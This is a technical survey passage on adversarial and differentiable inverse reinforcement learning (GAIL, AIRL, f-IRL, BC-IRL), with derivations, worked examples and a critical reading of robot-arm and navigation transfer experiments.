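In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) avoided the partition function by training a classifier. They started from maximum causal entropy with an unrestricted reward, which can take a separate value for every state and action. This is equivalent to having one feature per state–action pair, so matching the expert's features means matching its occupancy measure $\rho_E(s,a)$, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. They prove that the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers for this matching problem. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, so an exact match reproduces the expert's policy,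 which is also the target of action matching.

With a few demonstrations, however, an exact match would forbid every state and action that the data happen to omit. Ho and Ermon therefore penalised the mismatch instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric and bounded relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A discriminator $D_w(s,a)$, which estimates the probability that a state–action pair came from the expert, makes this divergence measurable from samples. (Ho and Ermon define $D$ the other way round.) Training alternates between a discriminator step in the direction

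$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\nabla_w\log D_w(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\nabla_w\log(1-D_w(s,a))\big]$$

and a policy step on the reward $-\log(1-D_w(s,a))$. The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move at once.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On Reacher, a simple two-joint arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL used few demonstrations, but it needed about as much practice in the simulator as it took to train the expert on the true reward.

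GAIL's ideal discriminator is $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. Once the policy matches the expert, this equals $1/2$ everywhere, and every action earns the same reward of $\log 2$. GAIL therefore produces a policy, but not a reward that still distinguishes between actions after training. Ho and Ermon also set the entropy weight to zero on eight of the nine tasks, so the policies for those tasks were not soft-optimal. Maximum entropy coincides with action likelihood only when the policy is soft-optimal.

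### AIRL

It is possible to build the discriminator so that it contains a reward. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, used

$$D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z}{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

"A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" (2016) proved that guided cost learning has the same reward gradient as training the discriminator $D_\theta(\tau) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z}{\exp R_\theta(\tau)/Z + q(\tau)}$ to tell expert trajectories from the policy's, where $q(\tau)$ is the policy's trajectory distribution and $Z$ is the normalizing constant. The optimal reward doesn't depend on the policy, because the discriminator is optimal whenever $\exp R_\theta/Z$ equals the expert's trajectory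 distribution.

When Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, implemented the idea, it worked only on the simplest of four tasks. On a four-legged "ant" it scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL. Fu and colleagues blame the high variance of whole-trajectory estimates and a discriminator that easily overfitted. Their own algorithm, AIRL, classifies single steps:

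$$D_\theta(s,a) = \frac{1}{1 + \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{-f_\theta(s,a)}}.$$

AIRL collects trajectories from the policy, trains $D_\theta$ to separate them from the demonstrations, and then improves the policy on the reward $\log D_\theta - \log(1-D_\theta)$. This reward simplifies to $f_\theta(s,a) - \log\pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy maximises $f_\theta$ plus entropy, as in the soft-optimal inner loop. Differentiating the classification objective gives the outer update:

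$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[(1-D_\theta)\nabla f_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[D_\theta\nabla f_\theta\big].$$

With 50 demonstrations, AIRL scored 1,239 on the ant task and performed about as well as GAIL overall. At the optimum, $f_\theta(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a \mid s)$, which describes the expert's actions rather than its goal. Fu and colleagues therefore also wrote $f_\theta$ as the sum of a reward, $g_\theta(s)$, and a shaping term, $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$, and proved that a reward that depends only on the state can transfer under certain conditions.

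Fu and colleagues' derivation that AIRL optimises the maximum-entropy objective assumes that the policy is optimal for the current $f_\theta$. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) argue in *f-IRL* that AIRL's gradient equals the maximum-entropy gradient only when the policy also matches the expert and the discriminator is optimal. A small example supports them. Suppose that there are four actions, $f_\theta = 0$, and both the expert and the policy choose uniformly. The policy is soft-optimal and the maximum-entropy gradient is zero. But $D_\theta = 1/(1+\tfrac14) = 0.8$, so AIRL keeps lowering $f_\theta$ until it reaches $-\log 4$. In runs of fixed length this particular shift doesn't affect the policy, but it shows that AIRL's updates can differ from maximum-entropy updates even when its inner loop is exact.

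### f-IRL

Ni and colleagues returned to a separate reward network and computed its gradient directly. Their method, f-IRL, matches the fraction of time spent in each state, $\rho_E(s)$ for the expert and $\rho_\theta(s)$ for the soft-optimal policy. For a reward that depends only on the state and runs of $T$ steps, the gradient of the mismatch is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left(\sum_t h\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s_t)}{\rho_\theta(s_t)}\right),\; \sum_t\nabla r_\theta(s_t)\right).$$

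The function $h$ depends on the measure of mismatch. For $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\theta)$, $h(u) = -u$. Gradient descent then raises the reward along trajectories that spend more time than average in states the expert visits more often than the policy does. A discriminator can estimate the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$, but it doesn't serve as the reward.

The derivation uses the trajectory model from 2008, so the gradient isn't exact for a soft-optimal policy when outcomes are random. With $h(u)=-u$, the gradient is also zero if the policy's trajectories never reach the expert's states, because the ratio is zero on all of them and so the covariance is too. Ni and colleagues found that learning was slow when the policy's states were far from the expert's, so they mixed expert trajectories into the average. This biases the gradient until the policy matches the expert.

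The table compares the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks. Each score is the policy's return as a fraction of the expert's after training on one demonstration, averaged over three runs. f-MAX is related to GAIL but uses a different divergence.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
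| f-MAX | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| f-IRL, $h(u)=-u$ | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The maximum-entropy baseline subtracted the reward gradient on the policy's states from the gradient on the expert's states. It did well on three of the four tasks, so AIRL's near-zero scores are not evidence against the objective the two methods share. Ni and colleagues tuned AIRL heavily but trained its policy with soft actor-critic, which reuses data from older policies, whereas Fu and colleagues had used trust region updates. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) later found that putting $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ in the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly reduces performance, mainly because the term works badly with soft actor-critic. This probably explains much of AIRL's failure in Ni and colleagues' experiments.

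### Why training was unstable

In GAIL, the reward for an action changes whenever the policy does. Suppose one state–action pair makes up 10% of the expert's behaviour. If it makes up 1% of the policy's, the ideal discriminator gives 0.91 and the reward is 2.4. If the policy overshoots to 30%, the discriminator gives 0.25 and the reward drops to 0.29. The expert's behaviour is the same in both cases, but the much lower reward may lead the policy to take that action less often again.

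Ho and Ermon had expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy. Orsini and colleagues tried this and found that the cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly, because the discriminator and the value network were still random. The overall gain was very small on most tasks.

A discriminator can also become too accurate. If the policy's states don't overlap with the expert's, a perfect classifier gives every policy state a $D$ close to zero. A hand 5 cm from the demonstrated path then earns almost the same reward as one 50 cm away, so the reward barely guides the policy toward the path. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, explain that the gradient of a perfect discriminator is zero almost everywhere. They prevented perfect classification by making the discriminator classify from a noisy, compressed version of its input that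 carried less than one bit of information. They report that this substantially outperformed earlier adversarial methods at learning movements from raw video.

Orsini and colleagues measured how much such choices matter by training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Without a regulariser, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. This fits the later work of Zeng and colleagues, who updated the reward more slowly than the policy. Regularisers made little difference on the four easiest tasks but helped on harder ones, and ordinary dropout and weight decay often worked about as well as methods designed for adversarial training. Learning from human demonstrations took more regularisation than learning from those of trained agents, although this finding rests on only two tasks.

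Some of GAIL's early success at walking may have come from rewarding the robot for staying upright, whether or not it moved like the expert. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so if an episode ends when the robot falls, the robot earns more by staying up longer. In the same study, Orsini and colleagues found that this reward did much better than the alternatives on tasks with variable episode lengths, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for how episodes end.

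### High reward only near the demonstrations

All these updates use only states that the expert or the policy visited. If a robot arm's reward is a weighted distance to the goal, changing the weight in response to one trajectory changes the reward across the whole table. A neural network can instead fit the data with a narrow ridge of high reward along the demonstrated paths. Once the policy follows the ridge, the expert and policy terms of the update both come from the same region, and nothing corrects the reward elsewhere. If the arm starts on the other side of the table, the reward there may not increase toward the goal.

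In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn and colleagues trained a PR2 robot from 30 demonstrations to pour almonds into a cup, then tested it with the cup in two new positions. When they kept training the reward and policy together at the new positions, 84.7% of the almonds landed in the cup. When they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it, 34% did. They suggest that samples from the new positions help train the reward to distinguish success from failure. On the dish task, the frozen reward worked every time, but the new slot lay between slots that the demonstrations had covered.

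They had already added two penalties to make the reward smoother, one on abrupt changes in its slope along a trajectory and one on failing to make steady progress during a demonstration. Both helped in simulation but evidently did not solve the problem for pouring. Retraining is easier when the task stays the same. In Ni and colleagues' experiments, where the starts, goals and dynamics did not change, new policies trained from scratch on frozen f-IRL rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's return.

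### Adversarial methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the adversarial formulation as a theoretical starting point. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), which studies imitation among several interacting agents, presents GAIL both as maximum causal entropy with a regularised reward and as occupancy matching. Alternating updates are also still used in practice, for instance in He and colleagues' model of payment fraud. Newer algorithms are often compared with adversarial methods, and some replace the adversarial training of the policy and discriminator with trust-region updates.

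## Matching actions by differentiating through the policy update, 2020–2023

Action matching requires knowing how the policy changes when the reward changes. Neu and Szepesvári computed this derivative from a table of optimal values, which is as impractical for a robot arm as the table behind the partition function. In *Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Visual Demonstrations*, Das, Bechtle and colleagues (2020) instead differentiated the inner loop's computation. If the inner loop improves the arm's actions by gradient descent, each step is a formula that contains the reward's parameters, and the software that trains neural networks can differentiate it. They used a library from *Generalized Inner Loop Meta-Learning* (2019), which had described the general method of training for a few steps, evaluating the result, and sending the gradient of that evaluation back through the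 steps.

### Learning a cost through a planner

Das and colleagues wanted a Kuka robot arm to learn from a video of a person moving an object. A video doesn't show which commands would make the arm move the same way, so they compared the positions of keypoints. One neural network finds a few keypoints in each image, mostly on the object. A second, trained in advance, predicts how the keypoints will move when the arm changes its joint angles.

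The learned cost $C_\theta$, which is a negative reward, adds up the squared distances between the predicted keypoints and their goal positions. In its simplest form, $\theta$ contains one weight for the horizontal distance of each keypoint and one for the vertical distance. The inner loop starts with a sequence of actions $u$, all zero, and takes a gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$u' = u - \eta\,\nabla_u C_\theta\big(\hat z(u)\big),$$

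where $\hat z(u)$ is the predicted path of the keypoints. The outer loss is $L = \sum_t\|z_t - \hat z_t(u')\|^2$, where $z_t$ are the keypoints in the demonstration. By the chain rule, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat z}\,\frac{\partial\hat z}{\partial u'}\,\frac{\partial u'}{\partial\theta}, \qquad \frac{\partial u'}{\partial\theta} = -\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 C_\theta}{\partial u\,\partial\theta}.$$

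The mixed second derivative measures how a change in each weight alters the push on each action.

This loss matches states, not actions. Matching states also matches actions only if a single action could have produced each movement of the keypoints, but an arm with seven joints can usually move an object the same way with several combinations of joint angles. The method's hypergradient links it to action matching.

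Differentiating through a single gradient step also makes the learned cost depend on the step size. Suppose an action $u$ moves a keypoint from 0 to $u$, the goal is at 1, and the cost is $\theta(u-1)^2$. The cost is lowest at the goal for every positive $\theta$, but a single step from zero reaches $u' = 2\eta\theta$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the step size that Das and colleagues used, the outer loss is therefore lowest at $\theta = 500$. A planner with a different step size would need a different $\theta$.

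### An unstable baseline

Das and colleagues compared their method with apprenticeship learning, Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm, on a simulated Kuka with known dynamics and exact keypoints. They used each algorithm to learn a cost from one demonstration of reaching or placing, then tested the cost on five others. Their method converged to a good solution, while apprenticeship learning swung between good and bad ones. They believe apprenticeship learning was unstable because its outer loop changes the weights without computing how that will change the plan.

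The baseline's design may also explain some of the swings. In each round, it chooses the weights under which the expert beats all the earlier policies by the largest margin, then finds the best policy for those weights. Abbeel and Ng guarantee that one of the resulting policies, or a random mixture of them, will perform nearly as well as the expert, but they don't guarantee this for the latest policy. For example, if the expert passes close to an obstacle in half of its runs, the optimal policy for a nonzero weight on close passes either always passes close or never does. Only an even mixture of the two matches the expert.

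The scale of the baseline's weights was also a problem. Abbeel and Ng limit the length of the weight vector to 1, and in the example above, a weight of 1 would move the keypoint only 0.2% of the way to the goal. In later tests on the real arm, the baseline's weights had a similar pattern to the other learned weights but were much smaller. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a larger step size at test time would have improved the baseline's results. The baseline did not use the maximum-entropy objective, so its instability is not evidence against that objective.

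### Tests on the robot arm

For the first test on the real arm, Das and colleagues recorded 15 automatically generated demonstrations in which the arm moved an object horizontally. They trained on one or ten of these and tested on five. The learned costs brought the predicted keypoints considerably closer to the goal than apprenticeship learning or an unweighted distance to the goal did. Ten demonstrations worked about as well as one.

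The learned weights were small for vertical distances and for a keypoint that stayed fixed in the background. These weights are reasonable given the demonstrations, but they limit transfer, because a cost function that largely ignores height gives little guidance if the next goal is on a higher shelf.

The second test used one video of a person moving a bottle sideways and then down onto a shelf. Das and colleagues fitted the constant weights described above, separate weights for each time step, and weights that changed smoothly over time. They then ran the planned actions on the arm from two starting positions, the second closer to the target. The table gives the mean squared distance from the goal keypoints.

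| Cost function | First start | Second start |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted distance | 26.96 | 15.76 |
| Constant weights | 40.99 | 3.61 |
| Separate weights for each time step | 6.12 | 3.53 |
| Smoothly changing weights | 4.26 | 4.40 |

From the first starting point, the constant weights did worse than no learning, probably because they could not represent a task whose direction changes halfway through. After training, both time-dependent costs emphasised horizontal distance early in the task and vertical distance later.

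These results relied on a good model of the dynamics. For the bottle task, Das and colleagues trained that model partly on data from controllers that could already roughly perform the placing movement. The method also requires the loss and the keypoint model to be differentiable. *Language-Model-Assisted Bi-Level Programming for Reward Learning from Internet Videos* (2024) notes that this requirement is difficult to meet with ordinary internet videos, and replaces the gradient with a search in which language models propose changes to the reward.

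### BC-IRL

Szot and colleagues removed the need for a dynamics model and compared actions instead of keypoints. Others had already used both ideas separately. In *Universal Planning Networks* (2018), Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues backpropagated the squared error in actions through a planner that minimised the distance to a goal image in a learned feature space. They then used the learned distance as a reward for other robots, including in a transfer from a three-link arm to a seven-link one. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) fitted a controller's cost by directly minimising an imitation loss, and in many cases recovered the expert's true cost. Both methods planned with a differentiable model of the dynamics.

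Policy-gradient methods don't need such a model, because they use sampled experience to estimate how to change the policy. In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) differentiated through a policy-gradient step to learn a bonus reward for an agent. Their outer objective was the task's own reward, such as the score in an Atari game. The bonus improved performance in most but not all of the domains they tried.

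BC-IRL, the method of Szot and colleagues, combines this kind of derivative with the loss from behavioural cloning. Let $\omega$ be the policy's parameters and $r_\theta(s)$ the reward. One basic policy-gradient step is

$$\omega' = \omega + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\omega}\Big[\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t-1}r_\theta(s_k)\Big].$$

It makes an action more likely if high rewards followed it. The outer loss then measures the new policy's error in the expert's states:

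$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|\pi_{\omega'}(s)-a\|^2\big].$$

The loss depends on $\theta$ only through $\omega'$. Let $g = -\nabla_{\omega'}L$ be the direction in which the policy's parameters should move to match the expert better. Applying the chain rule to the two formulas gives the direction in which the reward's parameters move:

$$-\nabla_\theta L = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\omega}\Big[\big(g\cdot\nabla_\omega\log\pi_\omega(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\sum_{k>t}\gamma^{k-t-1}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_k)\Big].$$

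For each action the learner tried, the dot product indicates whether making that action more likely would bring the policy closer to the expert's. If so, the outer loop raises the reward of the states that followed. Otherwise, it lowers it.

Unlike the maximum-entropy update, BC-IRL computes reward gradients only at states the learner reached, and the demonstrations affect the reward only through $g$. Szot and colleagues argue that the reward therefore has to guide the learner wherever it explores, not just separate expert states from others. But if the learner never gets near the goal, the reward there changes only as a side effect of changes elsewhere.

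### The algorithm with PPO

The version that Szot and colleagues tested uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and score the states it reaches with $r_\theta$.
2. Compute an advantage for each action, which is how much better it did than a learned value network predicted, and use the advantages to update the policy with PPO.
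3. Draw a batch of the expert's states and actions, and compute the squared error of the updated policy.
4. Differentiate this error through the PPO update and adjust $\theta$.

The next round continues from the updated policy. Without this warm start, the inner loop would need many updates to train a good policy from scratch in complex tasks, and the software would have to store them all to compute the derivative. Szot and colleagues make only one policy update for each change to the reward. On a simple navigation task, they found that more updates gave similar results but ran more slowly.

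Looking only one update ahead could be riskier in other tasks. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) shows that choosing a learning rate to minimise the loss after one step works poorly when training is both noisy and much more sensitive to some parameters than to others, as it usually is in reinforcement learning with neural networks. Rewards may behave differently from learning rates, but a five-step navigation task is a weak test of whether they do.

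Szot and colleagues also tried using a planner like that of Das and colleagues in the inner loop, with exact dynamics, and minimizing the squared action error in the outer loop. This method learned a useful reward for the navigation task but failed when they added an obstacle and extended the task to 50 steps. They suspect that the planner gets stuck in local minima and that differentiating through such a long plan is difficult.

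The reward depends only on the state, because Fu and colleagues had found that such rewards transfer better. This restriction also prevents the reward from simply favouring whatever action the expert took in each state, which would amount to behavioural cloning. A state-only reward can favour an action only through the states that the action leads to.

Differentiating through the policy update restricts which reinforcement-learning algorithms can be used in the inner loop. Soft actor-critic and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) train a network to predict the values of actions, then move the policy towards actions with high predictions. The reward doesn't appear in this second step, so differentiating the step alone with respect to $\theta$ gives zero. Szot and colleagues excluded both algorithms for this reason, but suggested soft actor-critic for future work because it needs less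 experience. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) identifies the same restriction in an update like that of Zheng and colleagues, and derives an alternative that needs only trajectories from the policy and so works with any learner.

### Squared error, spread and entropy

Squared error is a special case of action likelihood. If the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\pi_\omega(s)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, then

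$$-\log\pi_\omega(a \mid s) = \frac{\|\pi_\omega(s)-a\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac d2\log(2\pi\sigma^2),$$

where the $\pi$ inside the last logarithm is the number. The last term is constant, so minimising the squared error maximises the likelihood. But if an expert steers left around an obstacle in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, the squared error is lowest when the policy steers straight at it.

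The action-likelihood objective equals the maximum-entropy objective when the inner loop finds the soft-optimal policy, so BC-IRL would be close to maximum entropy if its policy had enough entropy and its inner loop converged. Neither condition held in Szot and colleagues' experiments. The weight on the entropy bonus was 0.0001 in the navigation task, 0.005 in a three-fingered robot task, and zero in a Fetch robot arm reaching task.

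The reward difference needed to match an expert scales with the entropy weight. Suppose an expert chooses the first of two actions 60% of the time. With an entropy weight of 1, the soft-optimal policy matches the expert when the first action's reward is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With a weight of 0.0001, the difference is about 0.00004. With no entropy bonus, a policy that chooses the first action 60% of the time is stable only if the two rewards are equal. A warm-started policy could then match the expert perfectly with a flat reward, from which a new policy would learn nothing. This is the same trivial solution as before, but it is less of a danger with a consistent expert, because the first policy could not have been trained with a flat reward either.

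### How much the reward learns from one update

The effect of the unfinished inner loop is also easiest to see with two actions. Suppose the expert always chooses the first, and the learner chooses it with probability $p$. The actions have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the learner's policy is a softmax, which picks them with probabilities proportional to $e^{\omega_1}$ and $e^{\omega_2}$.

The maximum-entropy update changes $r_1$ in proportion to the difference between how often the expert and the learner choose the first action. This difference is $1-p$, which is 0.8 at $p = 0.2$.

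For the differentiated update, start with the policy-gradient step. The learner's expected reward is $p\,r_1 + (1-p)r_2$, and its derivatives with respect to $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$ and the negative of that. One step therefore widens the gap $\omega_1-\omega_2$ by $2\eta p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$, and raising $r_1$ by one unit widens it by a further $2\eta p(1-p)$. The log-likelihood of the expert's action rises at a rate of $1-p$ as the gap widens, to first order in $\eta$. Multiplying the two rates gives

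$$2\eta\,p(1-p)^2,$$

which is $0.256\eta$ at $p = 0.2$. The last column of the table replaces the log-likelihood with the squared error in probabilities that Neu and Szepesvári used.

| Learner's probability of the expert's action | Maximum entropy | Differentiated log-likelihood | Differentiated squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.256η | 0.164η |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020η | 0.0008η |

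As the learner gets worse, the maximum-entropy update grows slightly, but the differentiated log-likelihood update shrinks to a thirteenth of its size. A larger outer-loop step size can make up for the small $\eta$, but no single step size suits both rows.

The difference comes from the inner loop, not the objective. If the inner loop had found the soft-optimal policy with a temperature of 1, the gap would equal $r_1-r_2$. Raising $r_1$ by one unit would then widen the gap by one unit, and the reward update would again be $1-p$. Implicit differentiation can recover this full response without storing every inner-loop step, because it uses the equations that hold at the inner optimum.

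The factor $p$ comes from the learner's exploration, since a policy gradient weights each action's reward by how often the learner takes that action. In a sampled batch of 50 choices at $p = 0.01$, there is about a 61% chance that the learner never tries the expert's action. In that case the policy update doesn't depend on $r_1$, so its derivative with respect to $r_1$ is zero. The robot arm has a similar problem with continuous torques when the expert's torque is far from the learner's mean, because a normal distribution's density three standard deviations from its mean is only about 1% of its peak.

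Softmax policy gradients are known to learn slowly from rare actions, even when the reward is correct. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, for a single repeated choice, the shortfall in expected reward after $t$ updates is at most $5/(tc^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability the policy has given to the best action. This guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 after about 1,250 updates if $c = 0.2$, but only after about 500,000 if $c = 0.01$. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain that a policy concentrated on a poor action can get stuck because updates from other bad actions make that action more likely. Their remedy gives more weight to actions that are both unlikely and better than average. A similar update in the inner loop might strengthen the signal for learning the reward, although Mei and Osband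 studied learning from a given reward.

BC-IRL's warm start helps when a task allows gradual improvement. In a reaching task, a slightly better torque moves the hand slightly closer to the goal, so the learner doesn't have to find the expert's exact action by chance. Each improvement makes expert-like actions more common in the next batch, which strengthens the learning signal. A task that requires an unlikely detour before anything improves would be much harder.

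The learner's exploration matters again when someone trains a new policy on the finished reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that policy-gradient training of language models is slow when the reward barely distinguishes between the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks every output correctly. They also proved that the same reward can train one policy quickly and another slowly. BC-IRL fits its reward to a policy that improves along with it, so a reward from late in training might work poorly for an untrained policy. In Szot and colleagues' reaching tasks, however, new policies did learn from the finished rewards, provided that the learning rates were suitable.

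## The 2023 experiments on transfer to new starts and goals

Szot and colleagues set out to show that the maximum-entropy objective produces rewards that are high only near the demonstrations, while action matching produces rewards that are also useful elsewhere. They froze each learned reward, changed the starts or goals, and trained a new policy from scratch. BC-IRL had the best or joint-best average in every transfer test, but the averages make the size and cause of its advantage look clearer than they are.

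### Four demonstrations in an X

In the first task, a point on a plane has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. The four demonstrations start in the four corners, so they form an X. Each new policy trained for 5 million steps, as many as the reward learning had used, and started from places where no demonstration had started.

Szot and colleagues compared BC-IRL with AIRL, f-IRL, guided cost learning and an exact version of maximum entropy. The exact version divides the plane into cells and computes the partition function without sampling. The table gives the final distance to the goal, averaged over three random seeds. The paper's formula squares the distance, so the differences between methods would look smaller in ordinary units.

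| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, familiar starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| Exact maximum entropy | – | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

Guided cost learning reached the goal while learning the reward, but new policies trained on the frozen reward failed even from familiar starts, so its score in the last column is weak evidence about transfer. Exact maximum entropy also did almost as badly from familiar starts as from new ones. Only the AIRL and f-IRL rewards worked well from familiar starts and much worse from new ones.

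Szot and colleagues label the figures after the ± signs as standard errors, but some of them can't be standard errors over three seeds. Distances are never negative, and the standard error of three non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean. For AIRL from new starts, the figure is 0.78 but the mean is 0.53.

If the figures are standard deviations over seeds, one AIRL run ended about 1.4 from the goal, while the other two averaged about 0.08, as they did from familiar starts. One run of exact maximum entropy ended about 1.1 away, and the other two ended almost exactly at the goal. Each method's average would then reflect one failure in three runs. If the figures instead describe the spread over episodes, the averages still mix good results with very bad ones. f-IRL's result is better evidence of a transfer problem, because it was poor and varied little.

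In the paper's plots, BC-IRL's reward rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction. AIRL's reward is X-shaped, high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere. The other baselines also learned X-shaped rewards. Both kinds of reward can explain the demonstrations. If a smooth reward like BC-IRL's is steep enough, a soft-optimal policy will go almost straight from each corner to the centre, so that reward would also score well on the maximum-entropy objective, but the objective gives little reason to prefer it to an X-shaped one.

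The exact version shows that poor sampling isn't the only cause of the X. Another possible cause is the reward network, which had 128 hidden units in all the methods and was flexible enough to represent a narrow ridge. The taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues used the same objective with only 22 features, and its weights applied to trips between any two places because a mile on a given type of road counted the same everywhere on the map. If distance to the goal had been the only feature in the 2023 experiments, maximum entropy could not have learned an X. The result is therefore evidence against using maximum entropy with a flexible network and few demonstrations, as researchers often do, but not against the objective in general.

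### Reaching with a robot arm

In the second task, a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. During reward learning, the goals lay in a cube with 20 cm sides, and each method had 100 demonstrations. Szot and colleagues then sampled goals from larger cubes that contained the first one. They compared new policies trained on the frozen rewards with the original policies, which had no further training.

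| Side of the test cube | Goals outside the training cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | BC-IRL's original policy | AIRL's original policy | GAIL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 49% | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| 40 cm | 88% | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 58% | 56% |
| 55 cm | 95% | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 37% | 35% |

The second column follows from the volumes of the cubes. On the 40 cm cube, seven eighths of the goals were outside the training range, yet policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94% of the time. So AIRL's reward transferred, although not as far as BC-IRL's. When Szot and colleagues excluded the training region from the largest cube, the success rates hardly changed, at 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL.

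On the 40 cm cube, retraining on either method's reward beat every policy transferred unchanged, by at least 24 percentage points. This supports learning a reward instead of cloning, whichever outer objective one uses. On the largest cube, however, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward did slightly worse than AIRL's original policy.

The paper's appendix gives AIRL's success rate on the largest cube as 38%, not 34%. The difference is small compared with the gap between the methods. BC-IRL's 76% has a standard deviation of 16 points over three seeds, and AIRL's 38% has one of 6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But its size varies a lot with the number of demonstrations:

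| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, largest cube | AIRL, largest cube |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 38% |
| 50 | 70% | 40% |
| 25 | 56% | 48% |
| 5 | 69% | 42% |

The averages over the four rows, 68% and 42%, are probably a better guide than the first row alone. Neither method clearly improved with more data. With only five demonstrations, BC-IRL's success rate on the 40 cm cube still rounded to 100%, while AIRL's was 84%.

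Szot and colleagues also continued training the original policy on the frozen reward. BC-IRL then reached 80% on the largest cube and AIRL reached 38%. On the 25 cm cube without the training region, AIRL's original policy succeeded 74% of the time, and a new policy trained on its reward succeeded every time. Strangely, continuing to train the original policy on the same reward reduced its success to 5%. The reward alone can't explain this drop, since it worked for a new policy. Orsini and colleagues had seen cloned policies deteriorate when training resumed with an untrained value network, and something similar may have happened here.

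In the third task, each of a TriFinger robot's three fingers had to reach a position without blocking the others. There was one demonstration, and the tests varied the starting angles of the joints. Across the three tests, BC-IRL's distance to the goal was between 0.0061 and 0.0065, and AIRL's was about 0.012.

In the demonstrated setting, AIRL's distance to the goal was 0.007 and BC-IRL's was 0.002. The new starts added about 0.004 to BC-IRL's distance and 0.005 to AIRL's. BC-IRL therefore learned a better reward for this task, but it had nearly all of its lead before the starts changed. Wider variation in the starts didn't make either method worse.

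### How much of the gap is learning speed?

A frozen reward can fail in two ways. Its highest value may be in the wrong place, so even a policy that maximizes it would miss the goal. The reward may also peak at the goal but give so little guidance elsewhere that a new policy takes a long time to get there.

The X-shaped reward has mostly the second problem, because all four demonstrations end at the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained a policy on AIRL's frozen reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, its distance to the goal fell from 0.53 to 0.08. BC-IRL had reached 0.04 in under 5 million steps, so the longer training closed about nine tenths of the gap. They attribute the rest to where the reward peaks, which was 0.02 from the centre for BC-IRL and 0.04 for AIRL.

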